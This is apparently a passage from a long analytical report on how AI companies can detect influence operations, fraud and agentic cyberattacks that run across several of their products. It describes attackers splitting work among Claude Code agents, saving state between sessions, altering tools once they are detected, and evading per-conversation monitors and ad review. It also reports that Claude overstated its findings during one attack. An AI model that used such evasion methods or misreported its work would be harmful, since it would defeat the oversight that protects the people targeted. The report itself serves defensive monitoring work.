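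OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two similar campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) gives the details in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators appeared to control a "Social Research Center" through an invented person. The centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and it recruited local people who seem to have done the research in good faith. Much of what it published was apparently their original work. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and they used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

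The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

The operatives in the Russian campaign also used ChatGPT to update their bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026).

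Unwitting staff are a particular problem for stage reviews. In 2020 Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known troll farm, ran a website called PeaceData that paid real freelance writers. Nimmo and Hutchins record that it also recruited an American, who did not know who was behind the site, to run political ads on Facebook. An ad reviewer who checked the advertiser's identity would have found a real American with a real address.

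### Why the content proves little

In an influence operation, the lie is often only about who is speaking, whereas a scam's demand for money is itself dishonest because the fund or prize doesn't exist. People are free to believe that data centres raise electricity bills, post about it every day, and use ChatGPT to improve the wording. A platform that removed such comments would mostly remove sincere ones. Some influence operations also use false content, such as forged documents, which a content filter has a fair chance of catching. But much of what the Social Research Center published was genuine research, which no such filter should flag.

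The wording of a message doesn't determine how many people see it either. In "Fish Food", another of OpenAI's February cases, a user connected to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

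OpenAI (2025) says it looks at patterns in how people behave instead of isolated exchanges with a model. One such pattern is a false location. In "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a Facebook page called El Horizonte posed as a news outlet with an editorial address in Argentina. Facebook's own information showed that the page's managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Another pattern is one person writing as many people, which also exposed the scammers who scripted a whole WhatsApp investment group.

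An AI company has an advantage in detecting influence operations because it can read users' instructions as well as the results. An investigator can learn almost nothing from a cartoon of President Trump, but in Tech and Tariffs a user described the accounts posting such material as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. One of the Trolling Stone users asked ChatGPT to help carry out orders that required every fake account to post 20 times a day.

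These signals can also have innocent explanations. A Chinese immigrant in Ohio might write prompts in Chinese, ask for answers in English, use a VPN and have strong opinions about electricity prices. A public relations firm writes in many voices. Banning people for the language and the VPN alone would punish many immigrants for having political opinions. The work reports and posting quotas are much stronger evidence, but OpenAI has them only because the operators typed them into a foreign company's chat assistant. More careful operators are presumably under-represented in its case studies.

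These cases lend a little support to cross-product monitoring. The Fish Food network used two OpenAI products, ChatGPT for text and the video generator Sora for promotional videos, but OpenAI doesn't suggest that the videos exposed the network. More often, the missing evidence was at another company. OpenAI began to investigate No Bell after a lead from Meta, and the user in that case had also made an image with Google's Gemini.

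### Agents that carry out the work

In the influence cases, the models mostly produced text and images for people to use. An agent can also carry out actions itself, such as searching a network or copying a database.

In the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, the operators' software distributed small tasks among several instances of Claude Code. Anthropic estimates the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the serious steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

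Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of the roughly thirty targets. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in its commentary *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that the operation's real impact is unknown.

Each task looked legitimate by itself, but Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection. Investigators seem to have joined the evidence from many sessions afterwards, when they mapped the operation. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as sustained. It could have been the volume of requests from one account or a pattern across several.

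The operators' software tied their work together by recording how far each attack had got and collecting results from multiple sessions. Claude also wrote structured files listing the services it had discovered and the credentials it had taken, which let one operator pick up where another had stopped. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

#### The 2026 cases

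By September 2026 this way of working had spread well beyond one state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. The company picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

One group of Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so each new session could resume the campaign. Thirteen other agents collected public material, including US military documents, on a schedule, and part of the operation kept running while the group was away.

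A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in drone makers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Its agents watched for signs that security products had recognised its tools, and then altered the tools. Defenders normally count on a new detection rule to delay an attacker, but in this case the delay may have been very short.

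Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, broke into software providers to reach the providers' customers. One of these criminals took data belonging to roughly 200 customer organisations from a single provider. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

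Attackers also use other companies' agents. Russian-speaking criminals used SpaceX's coding assistant Cursor to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other firms in 2026, according to a Reuters report based on data from the security company Gambit (cited in Fortune, 2026).

Investigators can now infer less from technical skill about who they are dealing with, because a lone activist with a good agent can do what once took a team. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from the rest in orchestration, meaning how they coordinate the work, and no longer in skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and those who orchestrate on a large scale may be easier to notice.

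### What agents change for a monitor

The most obvious change is speed. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, roughly one a minute. In another of the group's attacks, Anthropic reports, the intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that reviewed flagged accounts every morning could have missed the entire attack.

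Agents also spread misuse over many more sessions. When a lead agent divides a job among twenty others, each of the twenty may do something that looks minor and routine. Brown and colleagues found in the laboratory that a monitor that judges each conversation alone is poor at detecting this, so they and others have built monitors that analyze sessions in groups. A large number of sessions is weak evidence of misuse, because honest programmers now run dozens of agents too.

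Agents also act on other people's systems. A penetration tester, whom an organisation pays to attack its own network, makes many of the same requests as a criminal, and the operators of the September 2025 espionage campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools. The difference is whether the network's owner agreed, which the request may not show. Political comments pose much the same problem, because two comments can have identical wording and differ only in who is behind them. But a security firm can at least produce a contract if the AI company asks for one.

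Agents give the company more to inspect than a chat does. When an agent searches a network or opens a database, the results usually come back to the model to guide its next step. In the espionage case, far more data went into Claude than text came out, and Anthropic took this as confirmation that the model was sorting through stolen information and not writing explanations for a human reader. Someone analysing their own server logs would produce the same imbalance, so it is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. The company still can't see what happened on the victim's systems. An agent may record a break-in that never took place, much as scam workers may exaggerate their takings to a supervisor.

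#### Customers who are not who they seem

The change that most weakens ordinary account monitoring is the theft of *API keys*, the codes that identify a paying customer to the API. In Anthropic's cases, attackers stole the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's own. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners.

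A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the attack appear to come from someone else. It also breaks the assumption that each account corresponds to one operator. One operator can look like five unrelated customers, and one customer's records can contain both legitimate work and a crime. Banning the account would cut off the business whose key was stolen. A monitor would have to separate the two kinds of activity within the account, perhaps by detecting that a key used for a year to answer shoppers' questions is now being used to scan government networks.

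Even when a key hasn't been stolen, thousands of the developer's own users may be using it, and the AI company can't see them. Fraudulent resellers make this worse by selling access to strangers through accounts they often don't own. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

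These cases give good reason to join evidence across sessions and accounts, but less reason to join it across products, because the activity seems to have run mostly through Claude Code and the API. An operator who used the chat assistant to write phishing emails and the agent to carry out the break-in would be a better example.

### Fraud, influence and agents compared

| | Fraud | Influence | Agents |
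|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator hands on | A person, through a link, promo code or referral | Text and images, to the accounts or outlets that will publish them | Files of targets, findings and stolen credentials, to the next session or team |
| What each piece resembles | Advertising, courtship, translation | A sincere opinion or ordinary journalism | Programming or an authorised security test |
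| Which signals tend to last | Web domains, tracking codes, payment accounts | Personas, established accounts, staff routines and reports | Target lists, saved instructions, the way the work is organised |
| Which signals change easily | Ad wording, personas | Wording, hashtags, throwaway accounts | API keys, malware |
| How fast harm comes | Often over days or weeks, payment by payment | Over weeks or months, if at all, but sooner for harassment | Within hours |

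The handoff is easiest to follow in fraud because scammers must bring the target to their own site or chat, even if they disguise the link or put it in a picture. Influence operators don't need to send their audience anywhere. In Fish Food, OpenAI matched the exact words of ChatGPT's output to posts on X and Telegram, but it could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to those platforms. Someone may have copied and pasted it. Light editing makes this kind of matching harder, and some operators already remove the em dashes that they think give AI text away.

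When an agent works on a campaign over several sessions, the handoff between them may pass through the AI company's own systems more than once. An operator can keep the campaign's files on a private server, but the agent has to read at least some of them before it can resume the work. The same list of targets could then appear at the start of session after session, even if the operator has changed API keys in between. A monitor could look for that repetition, but it would also flag an honest security firm that tests the same clients every month.

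The faster the misuse, the less harm a correct judgement can prevent. In a romance scam, where the victim pays bit by bit, even a late judgement can prevent most of the loss. The Takaichi campaign took about two weeks to get from a refused plan to a status report, long enough for an analyst to read both. In the fastest of the ShinyHunters break-ins, an analyst who needed an afternoon to reach a judgement would have been too late.

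## Mapping a company's products and the handoffs between them

Before a company can monitor campaigns that run through several of its products, it must work out where one product can lead to another. The kill chain of Nimmo and Hutchins lists an operator's activities, and a product map covers the company's side of the same events. The map lists what each product would let an operator do, how people and work move from one product to the next, and who might notice.

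### Drawing the map

The first step is to list the products by what they offer an operator, which can differ from what the company built them for. An operator can use an advertising system to find strangers interested in a topic, and an API to talk to hundreds of them at once through one persona. Features inside a product sometimes need their own entry. For example, people use shopping inside ChatGPT, but it has its own rules, OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, so it belongs on the map as a separate product.

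The next step is to draw the handoffs as arrows. It helps to distinguish movements of people from movements of work. A person usually follows a link or presses a button, so the company may have a record of the click. Work often moves by copy and paste, as it may have in Fish Food, and leaves no such record. The map should also show exits to other companies. In the invented investment course, students left for a messaging app and came back to a payment page that the company's agent had built. Without the messaging app, the map would show two unconnected pieces.

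The third step is to mark who reviews each stage and what record remains. Some reviewers work outside OpenAI. Agencies that bring advertisers to OpenAI must vet them, and OpenAI's advertising terms forbid an agency to keep running a campaign once it reasonably suspects that the advertiser would fail those checks. As for records, *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, lists views, clicks, spending and conversions among the figures OpenAI reports. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, and it usually happens after the visitor reaches the page the ad links to. An advertiser who turns on conversion measurement therefore gives OpenAI some information about what visitors did next. A scammer could leave it off, but then couldn't have OpenAI's system aim the ads at people likely to convert.

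The company then needs one definition of harm for all the products. OpenAI has had a single set of rules across its products since October 2025, according to the changelog in its *Usage Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) applies those rules, including a ban on defrauding or misleading people, to ChatGPT agent. But the ad rules also exclude lawful things, such as wine and dating apps, so treating every ad violation as a sign of harm would flag legitimate wine merchants.

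A better shared definition describes what happens to people. For fraud, it might be "deceiving people to get money, personal information or access to their accounts, in any product". Each team can then describe what part of such a fraud would look like in its own records. The API team might look for a persona that asks people about their savings and then sends them to an adviser elsewhere. Influence operations and break-ins need their own definitions, because the wrong in an influence operation is hiding who is behind it, and the wrong in a break-in is entering a network without the owner's consent.

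Finally, each path gets a named owner, though one person can own many paths. The owner must be able to see the evidence from both ends and ask either team to review its part again. Without such an owner, each team can truthfully report that its own part passed review, and nobody has to explain the whole path.

### From 320 paths to 15

An operator could in theory use two or more of a company's five products in 320 different orders: 20 sequences of two different products (5 × 4), 60 of three, 120 of four and 120 of all five. A sixth product would raise the total to 1,950. These counts are low because they allow each product only once, and the staff of Operation "Date Bait" kept going back to ChatGPT. If an operator can return to a product after using another, five products allow 1,700 sequences of two to five steps.

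No company could watch 320 paths properly, but most of them need a handoff that doesn't seem to exist. The table below maps five OpenAI products from public information, so OpenAI's staff could probably add to it. A *Business Agent* is a chatbot inside ChatGPT that answers customers on a company's behalf, and ChatGPT Work lets advertisers create ads by writing prompts.

| From | To | What carries the person or the work | Basis |
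|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Ad | The ad appears below an answer, or the operator pastes in ad copy | Documented by OpenAI; copy-writing seen in Date Bait |
| Chat assistant | Business Agent | A business profile that the user opens from an answer | Reported at launch |
| Chat assistant | API | Code or persona instructions that the operator copies across | Suggested by Date Bait |
| ChatGPT Work | Ad | A campaign written from prompts | Documented by OpenAI |
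| Ad | Business Agent | A click on the ad | Documented by OpenAI |
| Ad | API | The advertiser's website, if its chatbot runs on the API | Inferred |
| Business Agent | API | The same website, where the agent sends buyers | Inferred |

These seven handoffs allow 15 paths: seven with two products, six with three and two with four. An analyst should keep a record of the rejected paths and the reasons for rejecting them, because a new button can make one of them possible.

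A path stays on the map only if the handoff exists. The remaining paths are ranked by how badly they could hurt people and whether any reviewer sees both ends. The path from an ad to a Business Agent to the advertiser's website should rank near the top. It can end in a payment, and OpenAI's ad policies don't mention Business Agents, so it is unclear whether the person or system reviewing the ad also examines the agent's instructions. The path from ChatGPT Work to an ad ranks lower. OpenAI reviews the finished ad whatever tool produced it, so checking the ChatGPT Work prompts as well would add less, though they might occasionally reveal what the advertiser was trying to hide.

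Date Bait suggests that misuse of the path from the assistant to the API can do a lot of damage, but copying and pasting between the two is hard to observe. The path should still rank high, because ranking by ease of detection would mostly direct attention to paths the company already watches. Numerical scores are probably unnecessary, since most of the inputs would be guesses.

### How OpenAI reviews an ad

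ChatGPT's advertising is a good place to try the method because OpenAI publishes unusually detailed rules for it. The version of 20 November 2026 was the eighth since March, so a map based on the rules needs a date.

OpenAI describes three levels of review for advertising. When an advertiser signs up, OpenAI assesses whether the business is legitimate and looks for signs of fraud. It then checks each ad's title, text and images together with the landing page. Finally, it reviews which conversations the ad may appear in. Automated systems do most of this work and pass some cases to people. If the systems can't examine an ad or its landing page, the ad can't run.

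The placement rules may protect some of the people scammers most want to reach. OpenAI doesn't place ads in conversations about a real person's loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. It also keeps them out of conversations where the user asks for help with fraud. Some system has to recognise those requests to apply the fraud rule, and its results would be useful to investigators too. The policies don't specify whether OpenAI's investigators receive them.

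Ads must also be consistent "end-to-end". An advertiser can't promote one product and link to a page for another, or use an acceptable ad to lead people to something forbidden. OpenAI's example is a food delivery ad that links to alcohol delivery. The reviewer compares both sides of a handoff, which is a modest form of cross-stage review. This comparison would miss the invented course because the fund appears only after the landing page.

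### Stopping a handoff without proving intent

Some of OpenAI's rules govern the links in ads. An advertiser must have a website or public profile that reviewers can examine and that clearly identifies the business. The rules forbid deceptive redirects, hiding content from reviewers, and linking ads directly to messaging chats or groups.

A reviewer can enforce the messaging rule just by checking where an ad's link goes. A florist's ad that opens a WhatsApp chat breaks the rule just as a scammer's does, and OpenAI can reject both without accusing anyone of fraud. Mistakes do little harm, because the florist can link to a website instead. A finding of fraud would need much more evidence, and a wrong one could lead to an honest business losing its account.

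The rule could disrupt a funnel like the one US state attorneys general described to Meta, in which an ad led straight to a prompt to join a WhatsApp group. To advertise on ChatGPT, the same scammers would first have to put up a web page. That would give reviewers text to read and a domain to compare with others; shared domains connected the fake convenience-store pages in Taiwan. Some targets would also drop out at the extra page.

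But OpenAI explicitly lets a reviewable business website offer messaging as a contact option, so a scammer can comply by adding one page between the ad and the chat. The rule makes this kind of funnel more visible and more work to set up, but doesn't prevent it.

The landing page's owner can also mislead a reviewer by changing the page after approval, or by showing one version to OpenAI's crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) and another to everyone else. OpenAI forbids hiding violating content in this way and says it keeps monitoring ads after approval, but it doesn't state in its policies how often it rechecks pages.

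A chat window is harder still, because a crawler can load the page without capturing what Daniel says in his tenth reply. Testers could pose as customers and keep chatting until someone asks for money. This takes staff time, so it makes most sense for the few highest-ranked paths.

A less obvious rule might help here, which requires an advertiser that connects people with another provider to disclose this before collecting their personal information. If the course was passing students to a separate fund, it broke that rule when Daniel asked about their savings, whether or not the fund was real. An analyst who had found the payment page could act on the missing disclosure while still gathering evidence of fraud. Without that page, the analyst would have no reason to suspect that another provider existed.

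### Ads that open a chat

Meta sells advertisers the handoff that OpenAI forbids. *Help grow your small business with ads that click to WhatsApp* describes Facebook and Instagram ads with a button that starts a WhatsApp chat with the advertiser. Meta offers a similar format for Messenger. It says more than 175 million people message a WhatsApp business account each day, so most of these chats are presumably ordinary shopping.

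Meta also promotes WhatsApp for the whole sale. An ad introduces the product, a chat serves as the sales consultation, and the customer buys on WhatsApp. An investment scammer would want much the same sequence. A ban like OpenAI's would remove a product that many honest businesses rely on, so Meta has to look for misuse within that sequence instead.

The format does help Meta somewhat with that, because an advertiser has to connect a WhatsApp number to a Facebook Page. Insider One's *Create Click to WhatsApp (CTWA) Ads*, a guide from a marketing software company, explains how. For the basic business app, the advertiser enters a one-time code sent to the phone. If the same business owns both the Page and an account on WhatsApp's larger business platform, approval is automatic. If an outside partner manages the account, the partner must approve the connection.

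These checks show that someone controls the number or has permission to use it. A scammer with a working phone can pass the first check. The checks still help with monitoring, because Meta knows which number belongs to which Page before the first customer writes. If Meta later removes the ad for fraud, it can look at that number straight away.

The handoff leaves another record when the customer arrives. According to *Digital Marketing*, a page from the messaging company Clickatell, the customer's first message reaches the business with a "referral" field containing details of the ad behind it. An operator gets this tracking as part of the service, whereas the Date Bait scammers had to make their own tracking links and promo codes.

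Meta's *How to keep your ads that click to WhatsApp up and running* advises advertisers to make sure an ad reflects what the business really offers. This guidance is for honest sellers and wouldn't stop dishonest ones. An assessor would want Meta to explain whether its ad reviewers, human or automated, also consider complaints about the chats these ads open, and whether removing an ad triggers a check of the linked WhatsApp number.

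### What a launch adds to the map

OpenAI has since built its own version of an ad that opens a chat. The first public signs came in August 2026, when MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described options that a limited group of advertisers could apparently see. Customers would chat with an agent instead of visiting a landing page. The advertiser could give the agent custom instructions, connect it to product lists and live business data, and add a form to collect customers' details.

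In September, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. On 10 November, it opened Business Agents to eligible US online shops and online-service firms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, reports that a business can pay for ads that lead to its agent. Ten days later, OpenAI's updated ad policies still banned ads from linking directly to messaging chats.

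The two positions are compatible. A WhatsApp chat takes the customer to another company's service, whereas a Business Agent runs inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI can presumably inspect the instructions and the conversation. OpenAI also requires the agents to disclose that they are AI, keep prices accurate, avoid pressure tactics, and get the user's explicit approval for purchases and for sharing personal data.

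Suppose the invented course qualified as an online service and turned Daniel into a Business Agent. He could no longer press students about a Friday deadline without breaking a rule that OpenAI can check. But if the agent had a contact form like the one MarTech described, a student could approve sharing a phone number, and the adviser could then make the same threat on WhatsApp, even though no ad had linked to a messaging chat. The form is therefore a handoff too and needs an arrow on the map.

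It may also lead through other companies' software. HubSpot, which makes software for managing customer relationships, lets businesses use its platform to follow up leads from ChatGPT ads, according to a Korean news report (최, 2026, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*).

A launch review can start by counting the paths a new feature adds. Without Business Agents, the table would have four handoffs instead of seven and six paths instead of 15, so the feature accounts for nine paths. Constantin reports that OpenAI is also working with Visa on payments by agents, although for now buyers go to the brand's own website. A payment service that people could reach only through a Business Agent would add five more paths, all ending in a payment.

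Some launches add no arrows to the map but change who can use the existing ones. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service tool for buying ads. The path from an ad to a website stayed the same, but many more businesses could start one. By November, OpenAI had 100,000 advertisers. Withdrawing a product also changes the map. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended an earlier checkout initiative, so whoever was responsible for the paths through it could remove them.

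European law now requires some of this work. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks, reduce them and undergo independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

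However, the duty may stop partway along a path. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational part. On that reading, a user who finds a business through a search and then chats with its agent could move outside the designation's scope. OpenAI could still voluntarily assess the whole path.

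Whether it has done so for Business Agents remains to be checked in its risk assessments under the Act and its system cards, the documents that AI companies publish about a model's tests and risks. The relevant test would follow a customer from an ad, through the conversation with the agent, to whatever the agent passes on. A system card that reports how often a model refuses to write a scam message would not answer the question.

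## Combining weak signals into one judgement

Someone who can trace activity from the first of a company's products to the last still has to decide how strong the combined evidence is. In the invented investment course, each of the four reviews could have produced a weak signal. Whether all four together would justify a ban depends on how rare operators are and how often an honest customer produces the same four signals.

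### Four flags and 100 million accounts

Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to operators. Each account covers all four of the company's products. This assumes the company has linked everything correctly, since wrong links would add errors. Each product's review flags half of the operators' accounts and 5% of all other accounts.

The strength of a signal is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of operators that show the signal divided by the share of other accounts that show it. In this example, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 50% divided by 5%, or 10.

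The ratio works on odds. Before anyone looks at the flags, the odds that an account belongs to an operator are about 1 to 10,000. These are the *prior odds*, which are just the base rate in another form. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior odds*, which take the flag into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One flag raises the odds of misuse to 1 to 1,000. If the flags are independent, each further flag also multiplies the odds by ten, so two flags give 1 to 100, three give 1 to 10, and four give 1 to 1.

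A clean result is also evidence. Each review passes half of the operators and 95% of the other accounts, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, which nearly halves the odds. An account with three flags and one clean result therefore has odds of about 1 to 19, compared with 1 to 10 from the flags alone. This applies only if the account used the fourth product. An operator who never bought an ad has no advertising record, and counting that as a clean record would make operators look less suspicious for using fewer products.

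| Accounts with | Operators | Other accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from one particular product | 5,000 | about 5 million | 0.1% |
| Flags from three or more products | 3,125 | about 48,000 | 6% |
| Flags from all four products | 625 | about 625 | 50% |

A flag from one product is nearly useless for picking out operators, because it flags a thousand honest accounts for every operator. Requiring flags from all four products makes half of the alerts correct, but it misses 9,375 of the 10,000 operators, including 625 that no product flagged.

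The false positive rate matters much more here than the share of operators that each review catches. If one product's review caught every operator instead of half of them, the precision of its flags would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision from 0.1% to 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that any detector could achieve that rate, and thought that a security officer who mostly received false alarms would soon learn to ignore them.

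Combining reviews is attractive because it can reduce false flags. If four mediocre reviews each wrongly flag 1 in 20 honest accounts, and their errors are independent, all four would flag only 1 in 160,000 honest accounts.

### Honest customers who set off every check

The multiplication assumes that the flags are independent within each group. Among honest accounts, for example, a flag from the ads review must not make a flag from the chat review more likely. Many medical papers deal with the same problem. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy*, for instance, warns that multiplying the probabilities of several test results is wrong when the tests depend on each other.

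Suppose 100,000 of the honest accounts belong to marketing firms. A marketing firm buys ads for new clients, runs sales bots on the API, uses the chat assistant to rewrite one message in a dozen voices, and uses the agent to build payment pages. Each product flags half of these firms, the same rate at which it flags operators. One firm in 16 gets all four flags, which adds 6,250 false alerts to the four-flag group. That group now contains 625 operators and almost 6,900 honest accounts, so its precision drops from 50% to about 8%.

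Someone who tested the products one at a time would hardly notice the firms, because they are only 0.1% of accounts and raise each product's false positive rate from 5% to about 5.05%. An analyst using those rates would still calculate a likelihood ratio of nearly 10,000 for four flags, when the true figure is about 900. To find this error, the company has to count how often honest accounts get all four flags together.

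*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding Meta business ad accounts that criminals have taken over. On 397 hard cases, an AI agent working alone wrongly reported a takeover 138 times. In 109 of these, the system had detected a change in the ads' content, language or target country. Another ten accounts belonged to agencies. An honest business entering a new market may change its ads in several of these ways at once, so several warning signs can have the same innocent cause.

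Precision in the Meta results also depended heavily on the sample. The agent's precision was 81% on a sample where about 70% of the accounts were compromised, and 25% on the hard cases, where about 15% were. The lower base rate alone would explain a drop of about that size, even if the cases had been no harder. A company that reports only the 81% gives a very misleading idea of what its analysts will see.

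Operators' flags can also depend on each other, and this can help. Suppose half of the operators are careless and each product flags 90% of them, while the other half are careful and each product flags only 10%. Each product still flags half of all operators, but about 3,280 operators now get all four flags instead of 625, and precision in the four-flag group recovers to about 32% even with the marketing firms included. However, the number of operators with no flags also rises from 625 to about 3,280, and nearly all of them are careful.

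A company would therefore like each of its reviews to miss different operators. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* similarly notes that if doctors count a patient as ill when either of two tests is positive, they catch more sick patients when the tests tend to disagree about those patients.

The best way to separate the marketing firms from the operators is probably to add a different kind of evidence. A fifth review of the same kind that again flagged half of the operators and half of the firms would raise precision only from 8% to about 9%. Suppose instead that an analyst compares what the ad offers with what the payment page sells, and finds a mismatch for 60% of operators but only 1% of honest accounts. The four-flag group would shrink to 375 operators and about 70 honest accounts, a precision of about 85%. This check works better because a busy marketing firm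 has no more reason than a quiet one to advertise lessons and then sell a fund on the payment page.

### Adding scores

The simplest design gives each signal some points and adds them up. Logarithms turn the multiplication above into addition. In base 10, a flag adds 1 point, a clean result subtracts about 0.3, and every account starts at −4 because of the base rate. Four flags bring an account to 0, which means even odds. Statisticians call this method *naive Bayes*, "naive" because it assumes the signals are independent. A marketing firm that raises four flags gets the same four points as an operator.

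CrowdStrike, a security company, uses a more elaborate version. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for catching people who misuse the company's own security platform, for example by logging in with a customer's stolen password and switching off its alarms. The system draws on five sources: the user's browser, what the user did on the platform, the internet address, facts about the customer's business, and any open security tickets.

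The system first discards events that look statistically normal. It then gives each source a score between 0 and 1. Investigators had ranked the possible warning signs from "somewhat bad" to "extremely bad", and a source's score depends largely on its worst-ranked sign. Each further sign of the same rank adds less, and reassuring signs lower the score. The system then computes a weighted sum of the source scores and a measure of how unusual the event is, and increases this total for the most unusual events. It sends the events with the highest totals to an investigator.

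Diminishing returns for signals from the same source partly correct for dependence, because five suspicious facts about one internet address may all reflect the same underlying fact. They don't help when signals from different sources have a common cause, since the system still adds those as usual.

In a five-month live trial, investigators reviewed 173 of the system's alerts and found 23 real cases, a precision of 13.3%. The company's older rules, each of which usually looked at a single source, had a precision of 3.7%, with 71 real cases among 1,925 reviewed alerts. The rules found more cases in total, but the high- and critical-severity rules had missed 19 of the system's 23, so it makes sense to run both. On 28 past cases, the system caught 39% and the rules 4%. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers tuned the weights on the same data, and some of the cases came from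 security tickets, which are one of the system's inputs.

A precision of 13.3% means that roughly seven in eight alerts are false. That is good enough for choosing which cases to investigate, but far too low for automatic bans. Each alert comes with the scores behind it, so an investigator can see whether to start with the browser, the address or the user's actions. During the trial, investigators also used these scores to find signals that kept producing false alerts, which the researchers then lowered or removed.

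Palma and colleagues found it better to have a language model collect the evidence than decide the case. Their agent works through an expert's checklist, asking for instance whether the ad links to a newly registered domain, and records each answer in a fixed form. Learned rules and a version of naive Bayes then make the decision. On the hard cases, this raised precision from 25% to 45% but lowered recall from 92% to 66%. The system raised 97 fewer false alarms and missed 13 more real takeovers. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the company does with an alert.

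All these systems need past cases to learn from, but fraud labels are often late and incomplete. If half the operators in a company's records are there because the ads team caught them, the ads team's flag will look like a much better signal than it is.

### Reading the whole conversation

Adding scores discards the content of the messages and their order. The fake lawyers in "False Witness" promised to charge no fee and later asked for a deposit. A system that adds scores might give both messages low scores, and the total wouldn't show that they contradict each other. A monitor that reads both messages could notice the contradiction.

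*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests a small, cheap model that judges the steps of a conversation cumulatively, so at step five it considers steps one to five together. The researchers collected 4,634 harmful tasks, including agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into innocent-looking steps within one conversation. Without the monitor, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

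With careful instructions, this monitor stopped 93% of the attacks. It did better than larger or more specialised models while costing 90% less and adding half the delay. It also remained effective when the attackers hid their steps among random, unrelated tasks. The researchers call the defence "surprisingly easy". That may well be true against an attacker who stays in one conversation, but the 93% figure doesn't measure how many honest users the monitor would interrupt.

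Work on scams also supports reading signals in sequence. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) deals with customers who tell a support agent about a suspicious payment. They reveal gradually how the contact began, who the scammer claimed to be and what form of payment the scammer demanded. The evidence needed to recognise the scam may appear only after several turns, so the researchers' model updates its prediction as the conversation goes on.

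#### A record for each user

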